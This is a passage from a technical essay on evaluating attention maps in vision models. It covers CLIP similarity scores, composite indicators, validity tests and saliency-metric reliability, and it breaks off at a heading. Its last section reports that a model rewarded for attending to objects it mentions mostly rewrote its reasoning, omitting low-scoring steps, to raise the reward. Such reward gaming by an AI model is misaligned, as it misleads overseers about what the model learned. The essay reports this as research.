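Removing the part changed the average score by at most 0.17, while changing the class as well lowered it by another 1.4 to 4.4. Scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 1.4 to 2.8, so the part's effect is much smaller than the ordinary variation between images. A high score for "tail" therefore mostly indicates that the image shows the kind of thing that has a tail.

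The averages also show why one threshold can't work for every concept. Architectural features that were absent from buildings of the wrong style averaged 16.71, higher than the 15.58 average for bird features that were present.

Kazmierczak and colleagues note that the images without the part include more close-ups, which tend to raise the score, so these images may have had an unfair advantage. The labels for CUB are also less reliable than the others, because an object detector labeled which features were visible. If it missed many of them, the failure rate would move toward 50% even if the score tracked the features perfectly. But the detector's errors do not explain the results for MonumAI and ImageNet, which use annotated parts.

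### Splitting the score into object and context

Kazmierczak and colleagues tried to fix the problem by dividing CLIP's similarity into a part due to the object and a part due to its surroundings. They started from the contributions of individual patches, heads and layers described earlier, which account for most of the similarity. This gives one small map per head for a phrase such as "tail".

They first replace each value in the map with the median of the surrounding 3 by 3 block, to remove isolated spikes from patches that store information about the whole image. This could also delete a real part that covers only one patch. They then use images with outlined parts to measure how well each head's map matches the right region. The head's weight is the average over these images of

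1 − exp(−α · IoU)

where α is a constant and the IoU compares the outline with the patches where the map is above its mean. A head whose map never overlaps the part has a weight of 0, and better overlap brings the weight closer to 1. If a head's weight is w, the method assigns a share w of its smoothed map to the object and 1 − w to the context. Adding up the object shares over all heads and patches gives the object score.

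The table shows how well the original and object scores distinguish images with the part from images of the same class without it, measured by the area under the ROC curve. Here the curve compares images instead of patches.

| | Original score | Object score |
|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 0.550 | 0.587 |
| CUB | 0.485 | 0.533 |
| ImageNet | 0.495 | 0.596 |

The object score is better on all three datasets but still close to the 0.5 of random guessing. One reason may be that the weight applies to a whole head. If a head has a weight of 0.6, then 60% of what it contributes from the background also counts as "object". The maps also improved slightly, with the average IoU for parts rising from 46.2% to 47.7%.

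Replacing the original score with the object score in concept bottleneck models lowered classification accuracy by less than one percentage point on each dataset. Kazmierczak and colleagues take this as a sign that the more faithful score can be used with little loss of accuracy. But on CUB the object score barely indicates whether a feature is visible, and the model still identified the species 64.9% of the time, compared with 65.1% using the original score. The scores must contain a lot of information about the species that doesn't depend on the named feature being visible.

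### False details that raise the score

Changing the phrase instead of the image reveals a related weakness. In *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) start with a short, correct description of a photograph, such as "a dog", and add one plausible but false detail, such as "on a skateboard". They call the result a half-truth. A language model generated the false details from existing captions, and the researchers kept only those they had confirmed by hand were false, leaving 1,437 comparisons.

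On COCO, a dataset of photographs of everyday scenes, CLIP scored a correct short description above the same description with a false detail added only 34.0% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The figure was 40.2% when the false detail was an extra object and 27.8% when it was a relation.

CLIP may score half-truths above short descriptions partly because it scores longer descriptions higher. To check this, Kargi and colleagues also added correct details and counted how often the correct longer description scored highest, the short one second and the half-truth lowest. CLIP got this order right in 18.9% of cases, compared with 16.7% for a random order. In another 15.1% of cases, the short description beat both the half-truth and the correct longer description, so CLIP had not responded properly to the added detail there either.

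Kargi and colleagues attribute this to the training, which matches images with full captions without testing the parts separately. The other captions in a batch usually describe quite different scenes, so the model can probably find the right one just by recognising the main objects.

This means a high score for "a gull on a lake" doesn't confirm that a lake is present. It also makes phrases of different lengths hard to compare. If an attended crop scores higher for "open water with small waves" than for "a gull", the extra words may be responsible.

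### Size, position and wording

Similarity scores also respond to changes that should not matter. For *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026), Agarwal, Patel and colleagues took photographs with one main object and simple captions such as "There is a dog", then changed the picture or the wording without making the caption less accurate. In a check of 480 pairs, most reviewers accepted both versions for 97.3% of them.

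Researchers tested CLIPScore and four other metrics. Moving the object from the top left to the bottom right of the same background raised scores by about 7% to 9%. Rotating the picture by 10 degrees changed them by about 4% to 6%. Scores were highest when the object covered 50% to 70% of the picture. With very small and very large objects, scores from CLIPScore and a similar metric were about 6% to 9% lower.

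These effects are much larger than the one in Kazmierczak and colleagues' test, where the presence of the part changed the average score by less than 1%. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different images and phrases, but the object's position could easily cause a small difference in similarity.

Cropping changes an object's size and position in the image. If one model's map gives a tight crop of a gull and another's gives a loose one, the crops may score differently for "a gull" even though both contain the whole bird. Scoring several phrases on the same crop avoids this problem, but the phrases have to be comparable.

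A single adjective in a caption can change the similarity score. Adding "African" lowered CLIPScore by about 7%, while adding "American" or "European" raised it by about 1%, although the pictures gave no evidence for any of these words. "Expensive" lowered it by about 6% and "cheap" raised it by about 2%. Agarwal, Patel and colleagues found that words with more negative associations in CLIP's text vectors tended to lower the score more.

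One proposed correction measures how much a score changes under such edits and subtracts a multiple of that amount from the score. It roughly halved the unwanted changes while keeping the scores' agreement with other caption metrics. But it was not designed to remove the effects of object size or category, which matter most for scoring crops.

### Swapping left and right

In November 2026, Chen, Lee and colleagues reported in *ANON* a case in which CLIPScore could not detect an error. Given a badly framed photograph, their model outputs how far to extend each side and a short explanation. In 500 of these explanations, they swapped words such as "left" and "right", "top" and "bottom", or "cut" and "near". CLIPScore was higher for the original than for the altered text in only 47% to 51% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance.

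The test may not have been entirely fair, because CLIP's standard text encoder reads at most 77 tokens and may have missed altered words near the end of long explanations. But the result fits the half-truth test, where CLIP did worst on relations.

Chen, Lee and colleagues therefore tested the explanations differently. They swapped all the direction words in an explanation and had the model generate the numbers again from the altered text. The sides the model extended changed to match the swap in 91.3% of photographs. When the researchers reworded the explanation without changing its meaning, the sides stayed the same in 99.7%. This is good evidence that the numbers depend on the text, but the researchers point out that it does not show how the model originally reached its decision.

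### Whether newer encoders do better

Larger encoders make CLIPScore somewhat better at identifying wrong captions. Nam and colleagues tested it on captions in which one object had been replaced by a similar one, such as a car by a bicycle. Average precision was 0.707 with the small encoder that CLIPScore normally uses and 0.763 with a much larger one.

Using information from inside the encoder can help more. Nam and colleagues use gradients to estimate whether each word raises or lowers the similarity, then combine the negative contributions with the overall score. With the large encoder, the method raised average precision to 0.806 and found the wrong word 83.6% of the time. But on machine-written captions in which people had marked errors, the small encoder did worse with the combined score (0.355) than with plain CLIPScore (0.385).

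Training on deliberate errors makes a bigger difference to results on half-truths. NegCLIP, an earlier variant of CLIP, also trains on captions with shuffled words. Kargi and colleagues' version, CS-CLIP, learns to score true short phrases such as "brown horse" above false ones such as "white horse". All three models in the table use encoders of the same size.

| % correct | CLIP | NegCLIP | CS-CLIP |
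|---|---|---|---|
| Short description above half-truth | 34.0 | 53.8 | 76.4 |
| All three descriptions in the right order | 18.9 | 32.2 | 58.2 |
| Spatial relations (What'sUp) | 41.4 | 42.6 | 43.5 |
| Negation (NegBench) | 30.6 | 28.6 | 32.8 |
| Recognising categories without further training | 63.6 | 58.2 | 59.9 |

CS-CLIP is much better than CLIP at rejecting false details, partly because its training phrases resemble those in the test. When a different language model wrote the false details, CS-CLIP's score fell from 76.4% to 67.2%, still far above CLIP's 28.6%. It gained only about two percentage points on separate tests of spatial relations and negation, and it became worse at recognising ordinary categories. A larger CS-CLIP reached 80.4% on half-truths.

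These results don't show whether CS-CLIP would pass the test with parts present and absent. Its training contrasts true and false phrases for the same image, but with a photograph of a cat whose tail is hidden, the encoder has to detect that the tail isn't visible even though "tail" is a plausible word for the picture.

Some newer encoders have a natural zero point. Google trained SigLIP 2 with a loss that treats each image-text pair as a separate yes-or-no question and includes a learned offset. But the question is whether the text belongs with the image, so a positive answer for "tail" wouldn't prove that a tail is visible.

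### Two uses of the same number

What a similarity score shows about a model depends on whether the model under test is CLIP, which produces the score. When CLIP classifies a picture by choosing the phrase with the highest cosine similarity, a high score for "waterbird" on a photograph of empty water is direct evidence of a fault in the model. The same is true of a concept bottleneck model built on CLIP, because it uses CLIP's score for "tail" to predict the class. Even when the picture contains no tail, the score is an accurate record of part of the calculation, but its label is not evidence that the model detected a tail.

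When CLIP is used to test another model, the similarity score is CLIP's estimate of how well the picture matches the text. As with region captions, two bird classifiers that attend to the same region will get the same score for "beak", whether or not either of them uses the beak.

Like a captioner, CLIP can make the same mistake as the tested model. If a classifier's map highlights only the water around a gull, CLIP may still give that crop a fairly high score for "a gull", and the researcher would record the spurious cue as the intended concept.

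Before relying on such a score, the researcher should test it on images of the same class with and without the concept, keeping the object's size and position similar. An area under the ROC curve near 0.5, like those for the original scores above, would mean that the score can't detect the concept in those images.

A model can use CLIP's image encoder without computing CLIP's image-text similarity. LLaVA-1.5, for example, passes the encoder's patch vectors to a language model and never computes their cosine similarity with CLIP's text embeddings. A low CLIP similarity for "beak" could reflect a weakness in the shared image encoder, but LLaVA-1.5 may still detect the beak from the patch vectors, or answer from the word "bird" in the question without using the beak.

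## Combining several signals into one score

Measuring overlap, captioning the attended region and computing a cosine produces three numbers for each model. Combining them into one composite score makes models easy to rank. Statisticians have long ranked countries this way on things like innovation and competitiveness. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's research centre, divides the work into ten steps. The important ones here are rescaling, weighting and aggregating the measurements.

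The choices in these steps can determine which model scores higher. Suppose two bird classifiers get the following results on the same 200 photographs (the numbers are invented).

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap: share of images where the map peaks on the bird | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Caption match: share of region captions that mention the bird | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Average CLIP cosine between the region and "a bird" | 0.24 | 0.30 |

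With the same models and photographs, the choice of score changes which model ranks higher. A scores higher on the plain average, 0.447 to 0.433. If we replace the cosine with CLIPScore, which multiplies positive cosines by 2.5, B has the higher average, 0.583 to 0.567. B also scores higher on the geometric mean, the cube root of the product of the three original values, 0.422 to 0.386.

### Rescaling

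CLIPScore changes the winner because it widens the gap between the two cosines from 0.06 to 0.15. In an average, a measurement's influence on the ranking depends on how much it varies between models. If the standard deviation across models is 0.20 for overlap and 0.02 for the cosine, overlap has ten times as much influence even though the formula weights them equally.

A common remedy is min-max rescaling, which sets the lowest value in the group to 0 and the highest to 1:

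rescaled x = (x − min) / (max − min)

The OECD warns that rescaling measurements to the range from 0 to 1 stretches those that lie close together and so increases their effect on the composite score. This is a problem for CLIP's cosine similarities, because in tests by Kazmierczak and colleagues, the presence of a part changed them far less than ordinary variation between images did. Rescaling them therefore mostly amplifies differences unrelated to the part.

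Min-max rescaling also makes each model's score depend on which other models are in the group. With only A and B, every value becomes 0 or 1, and B wins 0.667 to 0.333 because it leads on two of the three measurements. Adding a model C with an overlap of 0.50, a caption match of 0.80 and a cosine of 0.14 widens the caption and cosine ranges. This shrinks B's lead on both, so A now beats B 0.542 to 0.467, and C comes last with 0.333.

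Replacing the values with ranks protects against extreme values but not against this problem. The OECD gives an example in which seven indicators rank four countries, and each country receives 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second and 1 for a third. The totals are 13 for country a, 12 for b, 11 for c and 6 for d. If we drop country d, which came last, and award 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, the order of the other three reverses, with 8 points for c, 7 for b and 6 for a.

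Fixed reference points avoid this. For overlap, a natural zero is the score of a random map. For caption match, it is the share of captions of random regions that mention the bird. Suppose these are 0.20 and 0.25. If we rescale each measure so that its reference point becomes 0 and a perfect score becomes 1, A gets 0.75 for overlap but only 0.07 for caption match, while B gets 0.38 and 0.33. We can now also see that A's captions mention the bird hardly more often than captions of random regions do, which was not clear from the original 0.30. The cosine has no natural zero or maximum in practice, so a researcher would have to choose reference phrases or images for it, and that choice would again affect the ranking.

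### Choosing the weights

Most composite scores use equal weights, often because nobody has a good reason to prefer others. The OECD points out that equal weighting is still a choice of weights, and calls all weights value judgements. In an average, the weights determine how much of a gain in one signal makes up for a loss in another. With equal weights, a model in our example can make up for a loss of 0.10 in overlap with a gain of 0.10 in the cosine. Nobody would deliberately choose that trade-off, since a gain of 0.10 in the cosine is very large and a loss of 0.10 in overlap is fairly small.

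The OECD shows how much weights matter with the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight indicators such as patents and years of schooling. The OECD ranks 23 countries using five weighting methods. South Korea comes fifth with equal weights and second when experts compare the indicators in pairs, because the experts gave high weights to technology exports and university enrolment. The Netherlands falls from sixth to eleventh. Finland comes first with all five methods, so a clear leader can stay first even when the weights change a lot.

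Neither of our two classifiers is clearly better. If caption match and cosine share the remaining weight equally, A has the higher plain average whenever overlap has a weight above 30%, so A wins when all three signals have equal weights (33% each). With CLIPScore, overlap needs a weight of about 37% for A to win.

### Compensation

An average lets a high value on one measurement compensate for a low value on another. The OECD compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators with one that scores 6 on all four. Both countries average 6, although their conditions must be very different.

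In an attention-alignment score, compensation can hide the fault that the score should detect. For example, a classifier's map might peak on the bird in only 10% of images and on the water in the rest. If the captioner infers the bird from its surroundings, the caption match might still be 0.95, with a cosine of 0.30. The high caption match then raises the average to 0.45, above the plain averages of both A and B, even though the map usually peaks on the wrong region.

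The geometric mean limits compensation, because multiplying by a small number lowers the whole product. It gives this classifier 0.305, well below A and B, and gives the OECD's two countries 2.14 and 6. Another advantage is that multiplying one measurement by a constant doesn't change the ranking, because every model's geometric mean changes by the same factor. With CLIPScore instead of the cosine, B still leads A by the same ratio, 0.572 to 0.524. But subtracting a baseline can change the ranking, and a single zero makes the whole score zero. If an attention sink moves the peak of every map off the bird, the model gets 0 regardless of its other results.

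Averages and geometric means of a model's overall results also ignore whether the successes occur in the same images. A's map peaks on the bird in 80% of images and its captions mention the bird in 30%, so A could pass both checks in anywhere from 10% to 30% of images. For B, the range is 0% to 50%, so B might never pass both checks on the same image. Finding the actual figure requires counting the images on which each model passes both.

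Adding the measurements has a deeper problem. According to the OECD, a weighted sum makes sense only if the trade-off between any two indicators does not depend on the others. It mentions experiments in which several acidifying pollutants together harmed plants more than the sum of their separate effects. Attention-alignment signals do not meet this condition either. A caption that mentions the bird is useful evidence if the map lies on the bird, but if the map lies on the water, the same caption suggests that the captioner is using context, so the caption should not raise the score.

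### Attention F1

A composite can work well if its parts are closely related. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Just Attention*, proposed one for models that match images with sentences, where each word attends to a set of boxes in the image. They count a box as relevant if its IoU with the marked region for the word is above 0.4, and as attended if its attention weight is above a threshold. They then calculate precision P and recall R over boxes instead of patches. Attention F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

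F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision and recall need no rescaling, because both are proportions of boxes and run from 0 to 1. A model can get perfect precision by attending to one correct box, or perfect recall by attending to every box, but its other score will then be low. The harmonic mean of the two scores, F1, stays low if either one is low. For example, a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 give an F1 of 0.18, compared with an arithmetic mean of 0.55.

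The formula still reflects a value judgement that missing part of the object matters as much as attending to something else. That may be right for a captioning tool, but it lowers the score of a good bird classifier that needs only the head.

The steps around the formula also involve choices. Chen, Yuan and colleagues try attention thresholds from 0 to 0.1 and report the one with the best F1, so that a model does not score lower just because its attention is more spread out. For a phrase of several words, they keep the highest value of any word and then average over phrases. If the words of "a brown dog" scored 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the phrase would get 0.9. This makes sense for "a", which has no region of its own, but it hides a failure on "brown". Taking the maximum lets a high score make up for low ones even more than averaging does, and readers of the final number are unlikely to notice because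 this step comes before the averaging.

### F-CLIPScore

Nam and colleagues call their combined score for finding wrong captions F-CLIPScore. If s is the cosine between image and caption and wⱼ is the estimated contribution of word j, then

F-CLIPScore = (1 − s) × Σ wⱼ, summed over words with wⱼ < −0.00005

The contributions in the sum are all negative, so the score falls as the mismatch grows. A caption with no suspicious words, meaning all its words are above the cutoff, scores 0 whatever its cosine is.

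The formula multiplies the first factor by a sum, and the sum will determine most of the ranking because it can easily be several times larger for one caption than for another. The first factor varies little because CLIP's cosines do. For example, cosines of 0.24 and 0.30 give factors of 0.76 and 0.70, a difference of about 9%. Long captions also have more words that could add to the sum, since it isn't an average, so they are more likely to contain negative ones.

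How much the combination helps depends on the encoder. Nam and colleagues report results on nocaps-FOIL, a set of captions with one wrong object, in which many of the objects are less common. With the small encoder, average precision was 0.692 for CLIPScore and 0.690 for the combined score, F-CLIPScore. With the large encoder, it was 0.722 for CLIPScore and 0.794 for F-CLIPScore.

Both factors come from the same CLIP model, and the word contributions are based on gradients of the cosine in the first factor. If CLIP does not detect that an object is missing, the cosine may stay high and the word for that object may not receive a negative contribution. The two factors therefore do not act as checks on each other the way precision and recall do.

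### Double counting

A score that averages several signals has a similar problem when two of them share errors. The OECD calls this double counting. If two indicators with weights w₁ and w₂ measure the same thing, that thing has a weight of w₁ + w₂. In our example, caption match and cosine both describe the region's contents, which therefore have two-thirds of the weight. If the captioner uses CLIP's image encoder, or if CLIP decides whether the caption matches the phrase, an error in CLIP can also make both signals wrong at once.

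Averaging signals normally reduces error, but less so when the signals share errors. If three signals have independent errors of the same size, the error of their average is 58% of the error of one signal. If two of the three always make the same error, it is 75%. Both figures hold only if the errors vary randomly around zero. If CLIP consistently gives water a high score for the phrase "a bird", adding more signals based on CLIP will not remove that bias.

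One possible correction is to give overlap half the weight and divide the other half between the two signals that depend on CLIP. The table shows how this changes the two classifiers' scores.

| | Equal weights | Overlap counts half |
|---|---|---|
| Average, with cosine | A 0.447, B 0.433 | A 0.535, B 0.450 |
| Average, with CLIPScore | A 0.567, B 0.583 | A 0.625, B 0.563 |
| Geometric mean, with cosine | A 0.386, B 0.422 | A 0.463, B 0.440 |

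With this correction, A wins all three comparisons, so B's two wins depended on counting the region's contents twice. This does not prove that A is better, because a weight of one half is no more natural than a weight of one third.

A high correlation is not enough to establish double counting. The OECD mentions two indicators of business technology, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website. Their correlation was 0.88 in 2003, but they arguably measure different aspects of adopting technology. Overlap and caption match might likewise agree across models because good models do well on both. To establish double counting, we would need to know whether the two measures also tend to be wrong together.

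The overlap score, the crop for the captioner and the crop for CLIP all come from the same attention map, so an error in the map can affect all three signals. If the map peaks on an attention sink in the sky, the overlap is 0, the caption describes sky and the cosine with "a bird" is probably low. One faulty map has then produced all three bad results, so they are not three separate pieces of evidence against the model.

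### Do the signals measure one thing?

A composite assumes that its parts measure the same property, or at least different sides of one property. Psychologists have a well-known way to test this. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two traits with at least two methods each, and then comparing all the correlations. They set four conditions:

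- Two methods of measuring the same trait should agree clearly better than chance.
- They should agree better than measurements that share neither the trait nor the method.
- They should also agree better than measurements of different traits by the same method.
- The traits should be related to each other in the same pattern whichever method is used.

Many established tests did badly. In data on schoolchildren from 1934, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy measured by a word-association test. The ratings seem to have reflected mostly what classmates thought of a child in general. Campbell and Fiske also discuss a test of social intelligence from the same period. Three of its parts correlated at only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, while each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the part of a general intelligence test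 that used a similar task. There was little sign that social intelligence was a separate ability.

Researchers still use the approach. Marsh et al. (2026) call it highly cited and extend it with latent correlations, which estimate how strongly two traits would be related if the measurements had no random error.

To apply the test here, we can treat models as the people and reliance on a particular part of the image as the trait. The traits should be able to vary separately, so bird and background would be a poor choice, because any attention that is not on one must be on the other. We could instead take 40 bird classifiers and measure how much each relies on the beak and how much on boats in the background. We would measure each trait by two methods, first by how much the model's attention map overlaps the region, and then by how much the output changes when we edit that region.

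If overlap with the beak has a correlation of 0.50 with the effect of editing the beak and 0.10 with the effect of editing the boat, it passes the first two conditions. But it fails the third if it has a correlation of 0.60 with overlap with the boat. Some models would then have high overlap with every small region and others low overlap, perhaps because their sinks absorb different amounts of attention. In that case, the overlap score would partly measure sinks. The fourth condition would also fail if models that respond to edits of the beak tend not to respond to edits of the boat, because the two overlap scores are positively correlated.

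Existing results already allow a partial test. IoU and the pointing game agreed closely on the ranking of the ImageNet classifiers that Bang and colleagues tested. Both formulas use the same maps, so Campbell and Fiske would call this reliability, which is agreement between very similar methods. They reserve "validity" for agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Comparing VIGOR scores from attention maps with those from Grad-CAM maps comes closer to a test of validity, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of only about 0.3 across 23 models. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.6, which includes zero, so even the first condition is in doubt.

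Agreement between caption match and cosine would be closer to evidence of reliability than of validity, because both are computed from the same crop and may rely on the same encoder. Adding more captioners or more versions of CLIP does not solve this. Changing the region and rerunning the classifier would be a much more independent method, because the result comes from the model being tested, unlike a caption or a cosine.

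When two methods disagree, Campbell and Fiske suggest three explanations: neither method works, one of them measures something else, or the trait is not a single thing. The last seems likely for attention alignment. A classifier can attend to the bird but use the wrong feature of it, or use the bird correctly while an attention sink distorts the attention map. Attending to the right region and using the right feature are then separate properties, and averaging them does not give a meaningful score.

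### How reliable the checks on faithfulness are

One possible fix for a composite score is to add a measure of the map's faithfulness. Such measures usually track how fast the model's output falls as pixels are removed in order of their importance on the map. Unlike overlap scores, they need no reference region.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that the standard measures of this kind were unreliable. They borrowed their tests from psychology, treating each image as a judge that ranks several ways of making a map. They trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and made five maps for each of the 10,000 test images. Four came from attribution methods and the fifth from an edge detector that had no access to the network.

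To measure how well the images agreed on the ranking, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value Tomsett and colleagues found was 0.48, partly because the edge detector's rank was consistent across images. Without the edge detector, the highest was 0.37. Average scores may therefore be a poor guide to which type of map is best for the next image.

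The measures also gave conflicting results. One removes the most important pixels first and scores a map higher if the output drops quickly. Another removes the least important pixels first and scores a map higher if the output drops slowly. If both tracked faithfulness, a map with a fast drop on one should have a slow drop on the other, so the correlation between the two drops should be negative. It was positive for all five types of map, ranging from 0.11 to 0.77. Some images probably lose their label quickly whichever pixels are removed, which would be a method effect in Campbell and Fiske's sense. The edge detector was among the best on the second measure, although its maps contain no information about the network.

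Tomsett and colleagues found that even filling the removed pixels with random colours instead of the average colour changed how some measures ranked the map-making methods. They stress that they studied only one network and that the results may not hold in general. They advise using several measures and finding out why they disagree, which averaging the measures would make harder.

A later experiment compared such measures with a known right answer. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that training a network on artificial images is not enough to know what the network uses. In one of their examples, a network reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the objects in the centre of the image that were supposed to matter. They therefore set a network's weights by hand so that it counts the pixels of certain colours and reports the most common colour. By design, every pixel of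 those colours is relevant and equally important.

They ranked several map-making methods by how well the maps matched these pixels, then ranked them again using each of three measures that change the image. Insertion adds pixels to a blank image in order of importance, Deletion removes them in that order, and Sensitivity-N changes groups of pixels and checks whether the output changes as much as the map predicts. The table shows each measure's rank correlation with the true ranking.

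| | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network reacts unpredictably to unfamiliar colours | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Network ignores unfamiliar colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

The first row imitates a trained network, which may respond strangely to images unlike its training data. To do this, Zhang, Li and colleagues added channels that respond to any colour outside the designed set and feed into the rest of the network at random. All three measures became less accurate, and Insertion became useless. This is good evidence for the common objection to tests that cover part of an image. The exact numbers matter less, because the experiment ranked few map-making methods, and a network that counts colours is much simpler than a bird classifier. The experiment did not include transformers.

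Measures based on location have done better on the test of agreement between images. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, arranged four photographs in a grid, two from a target category and two from others. They measured the share of a map's positive weight that fell on the two target photographs, a form of the mass share. For the network ResNet-50, alpha was 0.88 when the categories were cats and sports cars, and 0.71 with all 1,000 ImageNet categories. For VGG11, a smaller network, it stayed below 0.6 in every case, so the result depends on the model as well as the measure.

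The measures gave highly consistent results across images but disagreed with each other. Fresz and colleagues also calculated how much of the weight on the other photographs was negative, as it should be for evidence against the target category. Maps from B-cos networks, which are built to explain their own decisions, scored high on the first measure but close to 0 on this one because they contain hardly any negative values. No method did well on every measure. They also note that a map with all its weight on one pixel could get perfect scores, so a measure can be very consistent and still give a useless map a high score.

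All three studies rank methods for making maps, but the test of agreement is easy to apply to attention-alignment scores. A researcher can rank the models on each image and calculate alpha across the images. If model A beats model B on some images and loses on others with no clear pattern, the composite score's ranking reflects an average that may not hold for any particular kind of image.

### When one number is useful

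The OECD gives good reasons for using composite scores. They are easier to read than a long list of indicators, and people can use them to track progress over time and explain it to the public. Someone who has to choose 3 of 26 models for closer study needs to rank them, and a rough ranking may be enough if the next step is a proper test.

A composite score is probably most useful for monitoring. If a developer computes it for every new version of a classifier using the same images, scales and weights, many of the arbitrary choices matter less. A sudden drop is a reason to check the component scores, but these can also change while the composite stays steady. For example, if overlap falls from 0.80 to 0.50 while caption match rises from 0.30 to 0.60, their average stays the same.

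A composite score is unnecessary when one model is better on every measurement. That model will score highest with any positive weights, so the researcher can just report that it is better on all of them. The choice of formula determines which model ranks highest only when different models are better on different measurements, and that is when readers most need to see the individual measurements.

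### Profiles, minimum scores and sensitivity analysis

The simplest alternative is a profile that reports each measurement separately, next to its chance level. In the OECD's version of the technology index, Finland and Japan have similar overall scores, 74 and 70, but very different components. On a scale from 0 to 100, Finland has 19 for patents and 86 for internet use, while Japan has 100 and 21. A profile of our two classifiers would also show what to check next. A's map is usually on the bird but the captions rarely mention the bird, so the researcher should look at the crops. B's map misses the bird half the time, so the next step is to check for attention sinks or a spurious cue.

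For yes-or-no decisions, researchers can set a minimum for each measurement, so that a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. If a model needs at least 0.60 for overlap and 0.40 for caption match, A fails on captions and B fails on overlap. However, a model with 0.59 for overlap fails and one with 0.60 passes, although the difference means nothing. Each extra requirement also rejects more sound models. If three independent checks each wrongly reject 10% of sound models, together they reject 27%. Setting a minimum for the cosine would also require labelled examples, for the reasons given in the previous section.

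It makes sense to first require that the region affects the answer, because high overlap would raise a weighted average even if the model's answer does not depend on the region.

Researchers who do publish a composite can test how much the ranking depends on their choices. The OECD recommends varying the indicators, scales, weights and formula, and reporting the resulting range of ranks. For A and B, we can calculate the effect of varying the weights exactly. If every set of weights that adds up to one is equally likely, A wins 50% of the time with the arithmetic mean, 40% with CLIPScore in place of the cosine, and 32% with the geometric mean. It would be fair to report that the data do not determine which model is better.

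The analysis should also include sampling error. With 200 photographs per model and independent errors, the difference between the two plain averages has a standard error of about 0.022. A's lead is 0.014, so a new set of photographs could reverse it even if the formula stayed the same.

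## What happens when a model is trained on the score

Developers can use an alignment score to train a model as well as to judge it, by adding the score to the training objective. Training then changes the model in whatever way raises the objective. Ideally the model starts to rely on the right part of the image, but there are easier ways to raise an overlap score. A transformer could attend strongly to the bird's patches but give them tiny value vectors, or its early layers could copy information about the water into the bird's patches. In both cases, the attention map would highlight the bird while the answer still depended on the water. A model that writes about the image can also raise the score without changing its attention, by writing about something else.

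### Rewarding attention to the objects a model mentions

In October 2026, Berger and colleagues published Self-Saliency, which trains Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to the objects it mentions while reasoning about an image. Self-Saliency takes the target region from the model's own reasoning, rather than from the image and question alone as earlier methods did, because different lines of reasoning can lead to the same correct answer.

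They split the reasoning into steps and keep those that describe the image, such as "a gull is standing on the left". Grounding-DINO, a model that draws boxes around whatever a phrase names, then locates the objects in each step. The boxes together form the reference region. The step's score is the mean-over-maximum formula, applied to attention from the step's words in the two heads that Berger and colleagues selected from layer 22. The attention reward is the average over steps, and the total reward is

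R = 0.4 R(attention) + R(exact match) + R(judge) + R(format)

The middle two terms reward a correct answer, one by comparing it with the reference answer and the other by using a rating from GPT-4o mini. The model writes eight responses to each question, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely.

Berger and colleagues tested the result on 25 benchmarks and trained several variants as controls.

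| Model | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.1 |
| After training on examples of written reasoning | 62.7 |
| Then rewarded for answers and format only | 63.5 |
| Also rewarded for attention to a central rectangle | 63.4 |
| Also rewarded for attention to objects in the question | 63.3 |
| Self-Saliency, divided by the mean instead of the maximum | 63.2 |
| Self-Saliency | 64.3 |

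Most of the improvement over the original model came from the other training, and the attention reward added 0.8 points. It raised scores on 16 benchmarks, most of all on SalBench, a test of fine-grained perception (59.8 to 64.7). It lowered scores on the other nine, including HallusionBench, a test of hallucination and visual illusions (57.1 to 55.7).

Judging by the published error bars, the 0.8-point gain has a standard error of roughly 0.5, or less if we account for both models answering the same questions. This doesn't include the randomness of training. But the models trained with the three other attention rewards all scored within 0.3 points of the model trained without one, which is some evidence that training randomness is small, so the gain is probably real, though small.

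### What the model learned

Berger and colleagues compared Self-Saliency with the same model before the reward-based training. After training, its responses averaged 150 tokens, down from 230, and its steps referred to larger regions. They then gave both models the same 200 reasoning texts, half written by each model, so that only attention could differ. The share of image attention inside the mentioned regions stayed at 0.462 in the two rewarded heads and rose from 0.612 to 0.621 across all the heads in layer 22.

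Berger and colleagues conclude that the model mainly changed its text to fit its existing attention. This is easy to do because the reward is an average over steps. If three steps score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is 0.40, and leaving out the third step raises it to 0.55 without any change in attention. The omitted step might have described a small detail that mattered.

The two rewarded heads did shift their attention away from the corners, but mostly to other parts of the image's border, which already attracted too much attention. This flattened the peaks, which can by itself raise a mean-over-maximum score. Dividing by the mean instead prevents this, but it also removed the benefit.

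Self-Saliency does not seem to work only by flattening the peaks. The central rectangle was scored with the same formula, so flatter attention should have raised that reward too, yet the model trained with the rectangle did not improve. The version that divides by the mean might also have done better with a weight of its own. Berger and colleagues tuned the weight of 0.4 for the original formula and converted it to 0.033 for this version.

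The comparison also lacks a control, since it doesn't include results on the same texts from the model trained only on answers and format. That model may also have learned to write shorter responses, and its attention in layer 22 may also have risen slightly, so we can't attribute either change to the attention reward. The rise in layer 22 is small in any case. VIGOR found a similarly small gain, at most 0.2 points in average precision, after training models to locate objects.

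### CAMAL: training on outlines

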